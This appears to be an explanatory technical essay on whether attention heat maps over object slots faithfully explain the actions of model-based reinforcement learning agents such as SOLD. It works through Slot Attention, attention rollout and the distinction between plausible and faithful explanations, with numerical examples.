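# Attention over object slots as an explanation of what a model-based agent decides

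## How slot-based agents see, predict and act

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. Some recent model-based agents do this object by object. An encoder converts each camera image into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object or part of the scene. A second network predicts how the slots will change, and a third gives each slot a numerical weight as it chooses actions. Researchers often draw these weights over the image as a heat map and present it as showing what the decision depends on.

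*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a slot-based agent of the same name. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) introduced STICA, and *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) introduced COMET.

Take a scene close to one of SOLD's own tasks. A robot arm stands at a table. On the table are a green cube, a red marker at the place where the cube should go, and two distractor cubes, one blue and one yellow. The arm has to push the green cube to the marker. In the version that Mosbach and colleagues built, the reward at each step is

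$$r = 0.9\,e^{-20\,d(\text{cube},\,\text{goal})} + 0.1\,e^{-10\,d(\text{arm},\,\text{cube})}$$

with distances in metres, and an episode succeeds if the cube ends within five centimetres of the goal. The distractors do not appear in the formula. So there is some prior expectation of what a sensible decision should depend on, though only a rough one, since a yellow cube standing in the way matters to the push whatever the formula contains. The agent gets none of this information directly. It gets pixels and a reward.

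### Attention

The weights in all of these heat maps come from some form of attention, an operation that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) made the basis of the transformer, a network for machine translation, in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on a collection of vectors, or tokens. From each token it computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values:

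$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with that length.

Suppose the encoder has turned the scene into six slots: arm, green cube, goal marker, blue cube, yellow cube and table. A seventh vector, the output token, is learned, and the agent turns its final state into an action. For simplicity, assume the output token gives no weight to itself. If its scaled scores are 2 for the arm, 2 for the green cube, 1 for the marker and 0 for the rest, the softmax gives weights of about 0.36 for the arm, 0.36 for the green cube, 0.13 for the marker and 0.05 for each of the other three slots. Attention heat maps typically show weights like these.

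A real network produces many sets of attention weights, because each attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the layers are stacked. SOLD's decision network has four layers of eight heads, and COMET's has one layer of four. To get a single number per slot, the sets have to be combined somehow. The attention weights also leave out two other parts of the transformer. A small feed-forward network transforms each token separately after every attention step. Each step also has a residual connection, which adds the step's result to the vector the token already had, so the weights describe only what attention added.

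### From pixels to slots

The slots themselves come from a variant of the same operation, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first converts the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The slots supply the queries, and the image locations supply the keys and values. For location $i$ and slot $j$ the weight is

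$$\text{attn}_{i,j}=\frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l}e^{M_{i,l}}},\qquad M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,k(\text{inputs})\,q(\text{slots})^{\top}$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over slots. Ordinary attention would normalise over the image locations instead, and nothing would then stop all six slots from drawing most of their content from the green cube. With the softmax over slots, each location has a total weight of one to divide among the slots, and a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. This is the sense in which slots compete. At a location on the green cube, scores of 3 for one slot, 1 for a second and 0 for the other four give the first slot about 75 percent of the location. If another slot's score rises from 0 to 3, the two slots hold about 44 percent each.

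Each slot then takes the weighted mean of the values at the locations it attends to. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends old content with new, uses this mean to update the slot. Locatello and colleagues start from random slots and repeat the cycle three times. Because all slots share the same parameters, none is reserved for cubes or arms, so slot 3 may hold the green cube in one episode and the table in the next.

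One experiment suggests that little of this grouping is learned. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (Joy, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) removed every learned component from the slot module and kept only the competition and the weighted mean, which makes the module similar to soft k-means clustering. On Pascal VOC, a set of annotated photographs, and with features from a frozen pretrained vision network, the stripped version scored 37.4 on a measure of overlap with the annotated objects, against 38.3 for full Slot Attention. The result covers only one dataset and one set of features, but it suggests that a slot is best thought of as a cluster of similar image features, which may or may not match what a person would call an object. In Mosbach and colleagues' examples, the robot sometimes fills one slot and sometimes three.

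A robot needs slots that stay with their objects from one frame to the next. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) describes how SAVi, the video encoder that SOLD uses, does this by alternating two steps. A corrector applies Slot Attention to the current frame. A predictor, a transformer layer in which the slots attend to one another, then produces the corrector's starting point for the next frame, so the slot that held the green cube begins that frame with a vector that already fits it. On CATER, a set of videos of simple moving shapes, SAVi reached 92.8 percent on a segmentation score that treats each object as a single cluster for the whole video, while Slot Attention run on each frame separately reached 7.3 percent. Most of that gap is presumably due to slots switching objects between frames, since Slot Attention segments still images of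 similar shapes very well.

The training signal comes from a decoder. It expands each slot $k$ separately into a full-size image $y^k$ and a map of unnormalised mask values. A softmax across slots turns these values into masks $m^k$ that sum to one at every pixel, and the reconstructed frame is the mixture

$$y=\sum_{k} m^{k}\odot y^{k}$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training reduces the squared difference between this mixture and the real frame. The mask of a slot is then the region of the image for which the decoder relies on that slot. STICA adds one refinement, a separate learned vector for the static background, which keeps the background out of the slots.

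### Predicting and acting

A world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts future states and rewards from past states and actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) formally defines it as a probability distribution with learned parameters, $P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$, over the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$.

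The standard agent of this kind is DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its state is one long vector for the whole scene. The vector presumably encodes the position of the green cube, but no known part of it is reserved for that. SOLD instead uses the set of slots as its state. Its world model takes the slots and actions so far and predicts the slots of the next frame. One form of attention follows each slot through time, and another relates the slots of a single moment. The model is trained to reduce both the distance between the predicted slots and those the encoder extracts from the real next frame, and the difference between the decoded prediction and that frame. *Slot-MPC* (2026) combines the same encoder with a similar action-conditioned predictor, but uses them for model predictive control, where the agent optimises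 a short sequence of actions at each step.

SOLD chooses its actions with an actor, a network that maps slots to a distribution over arm movements. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Both learn from sequences that the world model generates, a method SOLD takes over from Dreamer. The procedure starts from the slots of recorded frames. The actor proposes a movement, the world model predicts the resulting slots and reward, the actor proposes another movement, and so on for 15 steps, during which no real arm moves. Since 15 steps may be too few to bring the cube to the marker, the critic fills in the rest. Its target at step $t$ is

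$$R_t=\hat r_{t+1}+\gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,\hat v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat v$ the critic's own estimate, $\gamma$ a discount on later reward, and $\lambda$ (0.95 in SOLD) sets how far the target leans on the generated sequence. At the last step the critic's estimate stands alone. Training shifts the actor towards movements with higher $R_t$ and keeps some randomness in its choices, so that it goes on exploring. STICA also trains an actor and a critic on generated sequences.

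COMET instead runs 50 simulations of a tree search through possible futures. A policy network guides which actions the search tries, and a value network estimates the value of the outcomes. The search then supplies the target for training the policy network. A heat map of the policy network therefore relates to the output that guides the search, and only indirectly to the search's result.

Whether slots improve an agent's performance depends on the task. On the version of Push closest to the running scene, where the colour of the target is fixed, Mosbach and colleagues report a final success rate of 97.1 percent for DreamerV3 and 82.8 percent for SOLD. On four tasks where the agent had to find the odd one out among several objects, SOLD averaged 74.6 percent and DreamerV3 33.1 percent. When Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA's components separately on two navigation tasks, a world model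 over slots alone brought only a marginal gain, but the gain was noticeable once the policy and value networks also attended over the slots. Apart from performance, slots are attractive for explanation because they provide objects to attach weights to, which a single state vector does not.

### Two kinds of heat map

The agent described so far has at least two kinds of attention that people draw as heat maps over the scene, and they are easy to confuse.

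Perceptual attention runs from slots to image features and forms the slots. Its map for a given slot shows which parts of the image went into that slot. In the running scene, the blue distractor's perceptual map can be as bright and sharp as the green cube's, because each location's weight must all go to slots, whether or not what is there matters to the task. Reward does not directly shape these maps. COMET freezes its encoder before reinforcement learning begins, and although SOLD and STICA keep training theirs, the encoder's loss contains no reward term. Locatello and colleagues recommended inspecting the maps to check whether slots had specialised in unwanted ways, and wrote that more work was needed to establish how useful the weights are for explaining a network's predictions.

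Decision attention is the attention from the output token to the slots in the network that produces an action, a value or a reward. Combining its heads and layers gives one number per slot. To visualize it, Nishimoto and Matsubara average the weights in the attention layers and paint each slot's average over that slot's mask. Mosbach and colleagues make similar pictures with attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers. The decision network sets only the brightness in these pictures. The outlines come from the decoder, so a crisp green cube on a dark table shows that the decoder separates the cube well.

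Each panel in COMET's figures shows the encoder's perceptual attention for one slot as a bright region. Above the panel is a relevance score, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the policy or value network's attention to that slot. Only this score relates to the agent's decision.

Of the two, researchers offer decision attention as an explanation of what the agent does. Mosbach and colleagues present SOLD's maps as an insight into how the agent decides, and Nishimoto and Matsubara describe STICA's as showing the influences that guide its actions. Such a map can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful to how the network produced its output. Suppose the map for the running example gives the green cube 0.36 and each distractor 0.05, and the arm moves left. The arm might still move left if someone removed or shifted the green cube, so a large weight on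 a slot doesn't by itself show that the decision depended on that object.

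## Reading an attention map from SOLD's actor

SOLD's main published attention map covers a single movement chosen by its actor. Reading the map requires knowing which slots the actor receives, how their content can reach the action, and how the calculation turns four layers of attention into one colour per object.

### The Slot Aggregation Transformer

The main component of the actor is a network that Mosbach and colleagues call the Slot Aggregation Transformer. Its input is the slot history, meaning the slots of the current and earlier frames. *Learning Object-centric Latent Dynamics for Model-based Continuous Control*, a master's thesis by SOLD co-author Ewertz (2024), gives the fullest account of the design. Ewertz justifies the long input by noting that the arm may now hide an object that was visible ten frames ago.

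Each slot becomes one token. The network adds five learned tokens to the slots of every frame, with starting values that don't depend on the scene: one output token and four register tokens. SOLD takes the idea of register tokens from vision transformers. The network can build up intermediate results in them, and the output token can then draw on those results instead of holding everything itself.

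The tokens pass through four layers of eight attention heads each. Two changes to ordinary attention determine which tokens can read which others, and how easily:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\text{Mask}+\text{Bias}\right)V,\qquad \text{Bias}_{i,j}=-\alpha\,|i-j|$$

The mask sets some weights to zero, so no token can attend to a later frame or attend directly to the output or register tokens of an earlier frame. Anything an earlier frame contributes to the current decision must therefore pass through a slot token, which makes it convenient to draw a map over slots. Ewertz used eight slots per frame on the Push tasks. At step 21, with a history that starts at step 0, the output token can attend to 176 slot tokens, four register tokens and itself.

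The bias is ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases). It subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to the distance in time between the two tokens, so all tokens of one frame share the same subtraction. *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT* (2026) describes ALiBi as a soft mask, which fits its role here. The slope $\alpha$ is fixed by hand and differs between heads, so that different heads can cover different spans of time. Suppose, for illustration, that one head has a slope of 0.5 and another has a slope of 0.01. In the first head, a slot that is 15 frames old loses 7.5 from its score, and its weight falls to about 1/1,800 of what an equally well-matched slot in the current frame would get. In the second, its weight is still 86 percent of the current slot's. Because the subtraction happens before the softmax, it affects the weights that a map displays, and an old slot can look dim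 merely because of its age.

After the fourth layer, a small network converts the current output token into a mean and a standard deviation for each of four action components: three directions of movement and the gripper. The gripper component has no effect in the Push tasks. The agent samples its action from the resulting distribution.

The critic and the reward predictor have the same architecture as the actor but separate weights, so a map of the actor's attention doesn't show which slots the critic's estimate draws on. For instance, if the actor has learned to steer around the yellow cube, the reward predictor may still not use that cube, because the reward formula doesn't include it.

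### Attention rollout

With four layers, information from a slot can reach the output token even if the output token never attends to that slot. For example, the green cube's slot may attend to the goal marker's slot in layer 1 and pick up information about the goal's location. If the output token then attends to the cube's slot in layer 2, it receives information about both objects, but an attention map of layer 2 alone would show only the cube. A register token can relay information in the same way.

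Attention rollout tries to account for these indirect routes. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for language models. They start from the residual connection. If $V_l$ holds the token vectors at layer $l$ and $W_l$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads, then a simplified layer computes $V_{l+1}=V_l+W_lV_l=(W_l+I)V_l$. Rescaling so that each row sums to one gives

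$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I$$

and the rollout over $L$ layers is the product

$$R=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is an estimate of how much of token $i$'s final state comes from input token $j$. Multiplying the matrices gives the product of the weights along each path from $j$ to $i$ through the layers, summed over all paths. A map of SOLD's actor uses the row for the current output token.

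Take a small version of the running scene, with one frame, two layers, and slots for the arm, the green cube and the blue cube. There are no register tokens, the output token gives itself no weight, and the slots give it none either. With rows and columns in the order output token, arm, green cube, blue cube, let the first layer have

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&0.2&0.6\\0&0.8&0.1&0.1\\0&0.6&0.2&0.2\\0&0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1&0.1&0.3\\0&0.9&0.05&0.05\\0&0.3&0.6&0.1\\0&0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

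Each row lists where one token reads from. The green cube's slot takes 0.6 of its attention from the arm, perhaps because the push depends on where the arm is relative to the cube. In the second layer only the output token's row is needed. Let its attention weights be $(0,\,0.2,\,0.7,\,0.1)$, which become $(0.5,\,0.1,\,0.35,\,0.05)$ once the residual connection is included. Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives the rollout. For the arm, the sum is

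$$0.5\times0.1+0.1\times0.9+0.35\times0.3+0.05\times0.05=0.2475.$$

The largest term, 0.105, is the path through the green cube's slot. The same calculation gives 0.2675 for the green cube and 0.235 for the blue cube, and the remaining 0.25 stays with the output token's own starting value. Dividing the three slot values by their total of 0.75 makes them comparable with simpler summaries of the same two layers:

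| Summary | Arm | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two layers | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Rollout | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

All three rows are for the same network making the same decision. In the last layer, the green cube looks like almost the only thing that matters. In the average, the blue distractor comes second, well ahead of the arm. In rollout, the arm ranks ahead of the distractor, but the differences are so small that a heat map would look nearly uniform.

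The case for preferring rollout rests mainly on a test with a small language model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the final layer's attention weights averaged 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. However, the plain weights of the first layer did about as well as rollout, at 0.69. For a pretrained language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared each method with gradients instead. The correlations were very low for every method, with 0.13 for rollout at the last layer and 0.09 for plain attention.

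*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposes a rival method, objects that these tests had no standard independent of the network under study. This seems to me the wrong objection to a test of faithfulness, because an explanation is faithful if it reflects how that network works. A more serious limitation for this report is that both models processed text, and neither had slots, a recency bias or an action to choose.

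Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and everything the value vectors contain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms like "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact evolution of the network's internal states.

### From rollout weights to a picture

The rollout row contains a number for every token, including register tokens, but the picture shows only objects. Mosbach and colleagues therefore normalise the output token's rollout weights over the object tokens. The natural way to do this is to divide each weight by the total, as in the worked example. They don't say whether the total covers one frame or the whole history. The whole history is more likely, because they note that older frames look dimmer, and normalising each frame separately would remove most of that difference.

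They then multiply each weight by the mask of its slot. If $a_\tau^k$ is the normalised weight of slot $k$ in frame $\tau$, and $m_\tau^k(p)$ is its mask value at pixel $p$, the brightness at that pixel is

$$H_\tau(p)=\sum_k m_\tau^k(p)\,a_\tau^k.$$

At a pixel where the green cube's mask is 0.9 and the blue cube's is 0.1, the rollout weights from the example give $0.9\times0.36+0.1\times0.31\approx0.35$. The published figures show these per-pixel values both as a separate colour map and overlaid on the reconstructed frame.

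A slot's weight colours its whole mask, so a large object fills more of the picture with colour than a small one of equal weight. A slot with an almost empty mask is barely visible, however large its weight. SOLD leaves spare slots empty when a scene has few objects. An object behind the robot arm can also have an almost empty mask, because the decoder assigns the visible pixels to the arm, while its slot still carries information about it. The picture would then omit the actor's attention to that object.

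### The published maps

The main figure in Mosbach and colleagues' paper shows ten frames of the slot history from a single Push-Specific sequence, steps 2 to 6 and 17 to 21, coloured by how much the action at step 21 attends to them. They report that attention falls mostly on the robot and the green cube, and that the distractors get little in any frame. Weights fade with age, as one would expect from ALiBi, except for the red sphere that marks the goal. The sphere has been out of sight for 15 steps, and the actor attends to it in the frame where it was last visible.

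The exception, the bright sphere, is unlikely to be a by-product of the architecture alone, because an attention score has to be high to overcome the recency bias, at least in heads with a steep slope. A plausible explanation is that the actor retrieves the goal's position from memory. Ewertz discusses a similar figure in the thesis, where the goal disappears from view at step 4, and writes that the old frames let the model infer that the cube is already in place. That could well be right, but the figure doesn't show whether deleting the old sphere slot would change the action much. It also can't rule out that the actor gets the goal's position from the sphere's current slot, because that slot's mask is nearly empty while the sphere is hidden, so attention to it would barely be visible.

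Ewertz also notes that the long sequence in the thesis exceeds the 15 steps of context on which the actor trains. The main published figure ends at step 21, so it appears to exceed that limit too. ALiBi is used partly to help the network handle sequences longer than those seen in training, but these maps still show the actor working with more context than it was trained on.

Two other maps show lifting tasks. In the one from Mosbach and colleagues, the actor attends most to the gripper and the target block in the current frame, and it again draws on earlier frames for a goal sphere that is mostly hidden. The map in Ewertz's thesis shows a decision at step 6, after the gripper has closed on the target cube. In the current frame, the grasped cube gets the most attention. The goal sphere is hidden in that frame, and the actor attends strongly to the sphere's slot from the frame before and very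 little to the distractors.

Neither the paper nor the thesis tests any of these maps. They give no numerical score for how well the weights match the actor's behaviour, and they report no experiment that changes a slot, an attention link or an object and compares the effect on the action with the weight shown in the map. The evidence for the maps consists of at most four sequences and the researchers' descriptions of them.

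Ewertz ran one experiment that changes the scene. On Push-Distinct, where the target is the cube with a different colour from all the others, the simulator removed all but one of the distractors after the first frame. With only two cubes left, the agent needs the first frame to tell which is the target. SOLD's success rate fell by 9.8 percent and its average return by 8.8 percent, while DreamerV3's fell by 27.9 and 17.1 percent. This is decent evidence that SOLD's agent uses old slots, and it makes the memory explanation for the goal sphere more believable. But the experiment measures success and return, and Ewertz doesn't report whether the actor's map highlights the removed cubes in the first frame, which would have been a natural check.

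The paper's numerical results measure performance. The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. TD-MPC2 is also a model-based agent, but it doesn't use slots. The "no slots" column gives results for a version of SOLD with an ordinary image encoder that produces one vector per frame. This version has about 60 million parameters, compared with SOLD's 12 million.

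| Task | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | No slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-Specific | 97.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 |
| Reach-Specific-Relative | 91.1 | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 |
| Push-Specific | 82.8 | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Pick-Specific | 85.8 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 |
| **Specific, average** | 89.4 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 |
| Reach-Distinct | 91.8 | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 |
| Reach-Distinct-Groups | 69.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 |
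| Push-Distinct | 80.6 | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Pick-Distinct | 56.4 | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| **Distinct, average** | 74.6 | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 |

In the Specific tasks, the target has a known colour or, in the Relative version, is the reddest object present. In the Distinct tasks, the target is the odd one out, and in the Groups version the agent has to find the only colour that occurs once among five spheres. The comparison with the "no slots" column is good evidence that slots help on these tasks, especially where objects have to be compared. But success rates only measure how well the agent acts. An agent can succeed every time with a map that misrepresents how it does so, or fail with an accurate map. Both of the paper's maps come from Specific tasks, Push and Pick, on which DreamerV3 does better than SOLD. The paper has no map for the Distinct tasks, where slots make the most difference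 and where it would be harder to guess in advance which objects should be bright.

### Choices that change the picture

Drawing an attention map of SOLD's actor involves several choices that the network doesn't determine. The worked example showed how much the map depends on the method for combining layers. Nishimoto and Matsubara average over layers for STICA's maps, so a STICA map and a SOLD map may differ only because they were drawn differently. Even the maps of SOLD may not all use the same method, since Mosbach and colleagues name attention rollout, while Ewertz mentions only attention weights.

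Abnar and Zuidema also proposed a variant of rollout called attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from an input token to the output. They judged it more reliable than rollout overall, although the two were about equal at the last layer of the verb model. Attention flow takes much longer to compute, and it spreads weight more evenly over the most attended tokens, so a map made with it would probably show less contrast.

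Rollout can also exaggerate the weight of early frames, because SOLD's network can attend only to the present and the past. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout on a network without this restriction and warned that, under the restriction, rollout favours early tokens because more tokens can attend to them. Suppose three frames hold one slot each, and every slot divides its attention equally among the frames it can see. After two layers, the rollout for the newest slot gives 0.32 to the first frame and 0.24 to the second, though the slot attended to both equally. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see. Mosbach and colleagues don't mention such a correction, so part of the brightness in early frames could come from the method. This effect is unlikely to fully explain the goal sphere's brightness, because it would also brighten the distractors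 in those frames, and they stay dark.

The attention weights of the eight heads can be averaged or drawn as separate maps. Averaging is usual, and Abnar and Zuidema chose it for simplicity. In SOLD, it mixes heads that have different recency slopes by design. If one head with a shallow slope gives 0.8 of its attention to the old goal sphere and the other seven give it none, the average is 0.1, and the sphere may be hard to distinguish from the background. Eight separate maps would show that one head attends mainly to the distant past, but the figure would be harder to read. The SOLD paper does not state how its figure combines the heads.

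Whoever draws the map must also decide whether to show the share that goes to the register tokens and the output token. In rollout, this share belongs to their learned starting values, which contain nothing about the scene, so leaving it out is reasonable. But normalising the remaining shares then hides how large it was. If the slots hold 0.8 of the total in one decision and 0.2 in another, and the green cube has half of the slots' share both times, both maps would show the green cube at 0.5. On rollout's assumptions, though, the action draws four times as much on the scene in the first case. Printing the omitted share next to the map would solve this. In a map of the last layer alone, dropping the register tokens' share could also discard information from the slots, which those tokens may have absorbed by then.

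A map also depends on which step's output token it describes and which frames of the history it displays. A decision made once the cube has reached the goal may have little in common with the earlier decision about which side of the cube to push from. The main SOLD figure omits steps 7 to 16, but the paper's appendix shows the full history. A reader who saw only the last few frames would not see the goal sphere at all and might conclude that the actor ignores the goal.

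Finally, rollout produces one map for the entire action, even though the arm's sideways movement may depend on different objects than its height does. The actor's last layer turns the output token into eight numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each action component. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines attention with gradients to make a separate map for each class a classifier can predict. A similar method for SOLD could give one map per action component.

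## Stating what the map is claimed to explain

A testable claim about what SOLD's Push map explains must specify which output depends on the green cube, what change to the cube should alter that output, and roughly by how much. It is almost impossible to refute the natural reading of the map, that the agent looks at the cube when it decides how to move. If someone deleted the cube and the arm moved exactly as before, a defender could still say that the agent had looked at the cube.

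### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It argues that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. For a similar reason, it rejects comparing explanations with the answers people consider correct, since this measures what the model ought to do.

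The published case for SOLD's map rests on its attention falling on the objects relevant to the task, which Mosbach and colleagues can identify because they designed the task. But if an actor had mistakenly learned to steer by the blue distractor cube, a faithful map of that actor would highlight the cube and look wrong.

Showing that people work better with the maps doesn't help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. An agent that uses slots still needs testing, since Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence like any other.

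An early study of text classifiers shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) used a recurrent network with attention to judge the sentiment one party in a sentence holds towards another. They trained the attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for each label. On one dataset, crowd workers found the resulting attention a sensible explanation 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent without this training.

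Zhong and colleagues then masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking most reduced the network's confidence. Someone checking words in order of attention, highest first, would have needed about 17 checks on average to reach it. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total attention, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. By that measure, attention was a worse guide than chance to the most influential word, even though people nearly always found the attention sensible.

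The same training did make the attention faithful on a second dataset, where the passages annotators marked averaged fewer than two words. For correct predictions, the average number of checks fell from 8.46 to 2.02. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer passages in the first dataset included words the network didn't need. The trained attention agreed well with human judgement on both datasets, so looking at it could not have shown on which dataset it was faithful.

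### Asking for a prediction

The phrase "reasoning process" is difficult to turn into a measurement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace it with two conditions, which they call agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict how the output changes under a stated set of interventions. If $\Delta$ is the observed change and $\hat\Delta$ the change predicted from the scores alone, the condition is

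$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

for a stated tolerance $\xi$. Validity means that the interventions produce states of a kind that the model met in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for. Otherwise the observed change may only show how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

Madsen and colleagues wrote this definition for language models, including one whose output is exactly the sum of its concept scores and a stated remainder. An attention map has no such link to the output. A weight of 0.36 has no unit, and it can't be used to predict anything without a rule that converts weights into effects. Suppose the rule is that deleting a slot shifts the actor's average sideways movement by half the slot's weight, and that the prediction must be within 0.05 of the measured shift. With the weights from the running example, the predicted shift is 0.18 for the green cube (weight 0.36)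 and 0.025 for the blue one (weight 0.05). If the measured shifts are 0.20 and 0.12, the map passes for the green cube and fails for the blue one.

The validity condition affects which tests are worth running on SOLD. Its Specific tasks contain zero to four distractors, and the encoder leaves spare slots empty, so the actor was trained on some scenes without a yellow cube. But every training scene has a target, so deleting the green target cube, the obvious test of a map in which that cube is bright, creates a kind of scene that was absent from training. Moving the cube a few centimetres is a milder test and probably a fairer one.

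Madsen and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of a score from the accuracy of its label. For example, a score might correctly predict the effect of changing slot 3 even though the label "green cube" is incomplete because the slot also holds part of the gripper. Readers can treat a map over slots as a map over objects only if both the scores and the labels are accurate.

Neither condition has to hold everywhere for a map to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the model and the two will always diverge on some input. They prefer to assess how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. SOLD's maps might be fairly faithful while the arm approaches the cube and much less faithful once the cube touches a distractor.

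### Four claims about the weights

People use attention maps to support at least four claims, some stronger than others. The table lists each claim as it applies to the running example, where the arm, green cube and goal marker count as attended and the other slots as unattended.

| Claim | In the running example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The weight describes information routing | The output token took 0.36 of its weighted sum from the green cube's slot | The network's actual weights differ from those in the picture, or the picture shows another layer, output or time step |
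| Unattended slots are unnecessary | Changing the blue cube's slot leaves the movement as it was | A change to one unattended slot alters the movement by more than the tolerance |
| Attended slots are sufficient | The arm, green cube and marker fix the movement, whatever the other slots contain | A joint change to the unattended slots alters the movement |
| Weights rank or measure dependence | The movement depends more on the green cube than on the marker, or nearly three times as much | A dimmer slot has a larger effect than a brighter one, or the effects are out of proportion to the weights |

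The routing claim is the safest. For one head in one layer it is true by construction, so only a mistake in extracting or drawing the weights could make it false. With attention rollout it is an approximation, because rollout describes a simplified layer. Even an exactly correct routing claim does not show whether the information the output token received from the slot affected the movement.

Researchers easily move from claims about routing to stronger ones. Mosbach and colleagues write that SOLD finds the relevant objects while "disregarding slots that represent distractor objects". Taken literally, this means that the distractor slots are unnecessary, which one could test by changing them. Their evidence is that these slots received little attention, which establishes routing at most.

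Even if each unattended slot is unnecessary on its own, the attended slots may not be sufficient, because unattended slots can hold the same information. Suppose the goal marker is out of sight and two old slots both hold its position, each with a small weight. Changing either one doesn't affect the movement, since the actor can still use the other, but changing both leaves the actor without a goal. SOLD is especially prone to this problem because its slot history contains many copies of the same object from different frames.

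A map can also pass these two tests without being informative. If every slot is bright, there are no unattended slots to change, and the attended slots are trivially sufficient. Neither test requires a bright slot to affect the decision. Testing for that means changing the bright slots too and comparing the effects, which is what the ranking claim is about.

The early evidence on ranking comes from the debate over whether attention explains text classifiers at all. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed the most attended word from each text and counted how often the predicted class changed. Averaged over five datasets and five kinds of network, the rate was 5.4 percent with one common form of attention and 8.4 percent with another. These low rates alone don't refute the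 ranking claim, because in many texts no single word decides the class. But when they instead removed the word with the highest product of attention weight and gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to that weight), the rates rose to 8.2 and 11.7 percent, so in some texts a word other than the most attended one had more influence.

Measuring dependence requires a stronger assumption than ranking it. Adding up the weights of several slots to predict the effect of changing them assumes that the slots contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this linearity assumption behind heat maps in general, without necessarily endorsing it. The assumption looks doubtful for a push, because the right direction depends on where the cube is relative to the marker. The effect of moving one therefore depends on the position of the other.

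The four claims cannot be ordered so that each implies the next. A map could rank individual slots correctly and still leave out a pair of low-attention slots that can substitute for each other. Anyone who relies on a map should therefore state which claim they need and test that one.

### Naming the output and the contrast

"What the agent decides" can refer to the actor's movement, the critic's estimate, the predicted reward or the predicted next slots, so anyone who claims that an attention map explains the decision has to say which one they mean. A blue cube in the far corner may have no effect on the movement, but the world model still needs the cube's slot to predict where it will be in the next frame.

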